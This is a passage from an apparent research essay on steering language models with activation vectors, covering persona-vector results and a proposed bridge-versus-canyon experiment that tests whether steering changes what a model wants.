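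The vectors come from pairs of prompts. Each prompt asks for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". One prompt in each pair starts with an instruction to personify someone with a certain trait, such as a fear of marriage. The researchers then look for the direction in the activations that best separates the prompts with the instruction from those without it. They improved the method by giving more weight to tokens with high attention to the instruction, because the instruction matters more to some answers than to others.

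With this method, steering toward place-lovers succeeded 95.6% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 20% for an earlier method that always used the same token. GPT-4o judged the answers to five questions per concept. The scoring is generous because the researchers kept the best score for each question from several steering strengths.

The answers sound different from Golden Gate Claude's. When the researchers steered the model toward someone who loves Copenhagen and asked what skill it would most like to master, it chose Danish, so that it could explore the city's streets and chat with the locals. It presented Danish as a means of enjoying Copenhagen, and it spoke as a person who might visit rather than as the city itself.

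One answer is weak evidence of a desire, and questions about personal tastes make such an answer more likely. A model for which Copenhagen was merely salient might also have mentioned Danish. The benchmark measures whether an answer expresses the concept, not whether the model would act for the sake of the place. It also has no class for places separate from the people who love them.

### A task where mentioning the bridge has a cost

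The following comparison is a proposal. It would use an open model such as Llama 3.3 70B and three vectors:

- a topic vector, from an autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge
- a lover vector, made by Davarmanesh and colleagues' method from prompts about someone who loves the bridge
- a hater vector, made in the same way from prompts about someone who can't stand it

The hater vector is a control, needed because the lover vector also contains the bridge. Both vectors should make the bridge salient, so any difference between their effects should come from the attitude. The researchers would first adjust the strengths until each vector made the model mention the bridge in about half of its answers to ordinary questions.

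The model would then have to answer five questions about other things. If it mentioned the bridge, the session would end. If it got through all five, it would go on to a long conversation about a set topic, which would be the bridge in half of the sessions and the Grand Canyon in the other half. The instructions would name both places every time, so that the reminder of the bridge was always the same. The result would be a difference between two rates:

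D = (slips when the prize is the Grand Canyon) − (slips when the prize is the bridge)

A model that wants to talk about the bridge has a reason not to mention it when silence earns a long conversation about the bridge. Salience alone gives the model no such reason, because it pushes the model toward the bridge equally strongly in the canyon and bridge sessions. If the model slipped in 60% of the canyon sessions and 35% of the bridge sessions, the difference, D, would be 25 percentage points.

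| Vector | D if the vector only makes the bridge salient | D if it also changes what the model wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | About zero | Above zero |
| Lover | About zero | Above zero |
| Hater | About zero | Below zero, since a slip would get the model out of the conversation |

A model might want the prize and still be unable to hold back, like the dieter. A second version could avoid this problem by asking the model for a single letter. One letter would lead to a conversation about the bridge, and the other to a different topic plus some points that the model had been told to collect. Raising the number of points would show how many the model would give up to talk about the bridge. The letters would have no connection with bridges, and the researchers would swap them halfway through to see whether the model switched letters to keep choosing the bridge.

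The lover vector would also help check whether the task is too hard for a steered model. If neither vector had an effect, it might be, and the topic vector's failure would mean little. If only the lover vector worked, that would be good evidence that making a model dwell on a place doesn't make it want to talk about it. A model that kept quiet for five questions so that it could talk about the bridge afterwards would have a goal in Chalmers's undemanding sense, even if a sceptic attributed that goal to a bridge-loving character the model was playing.
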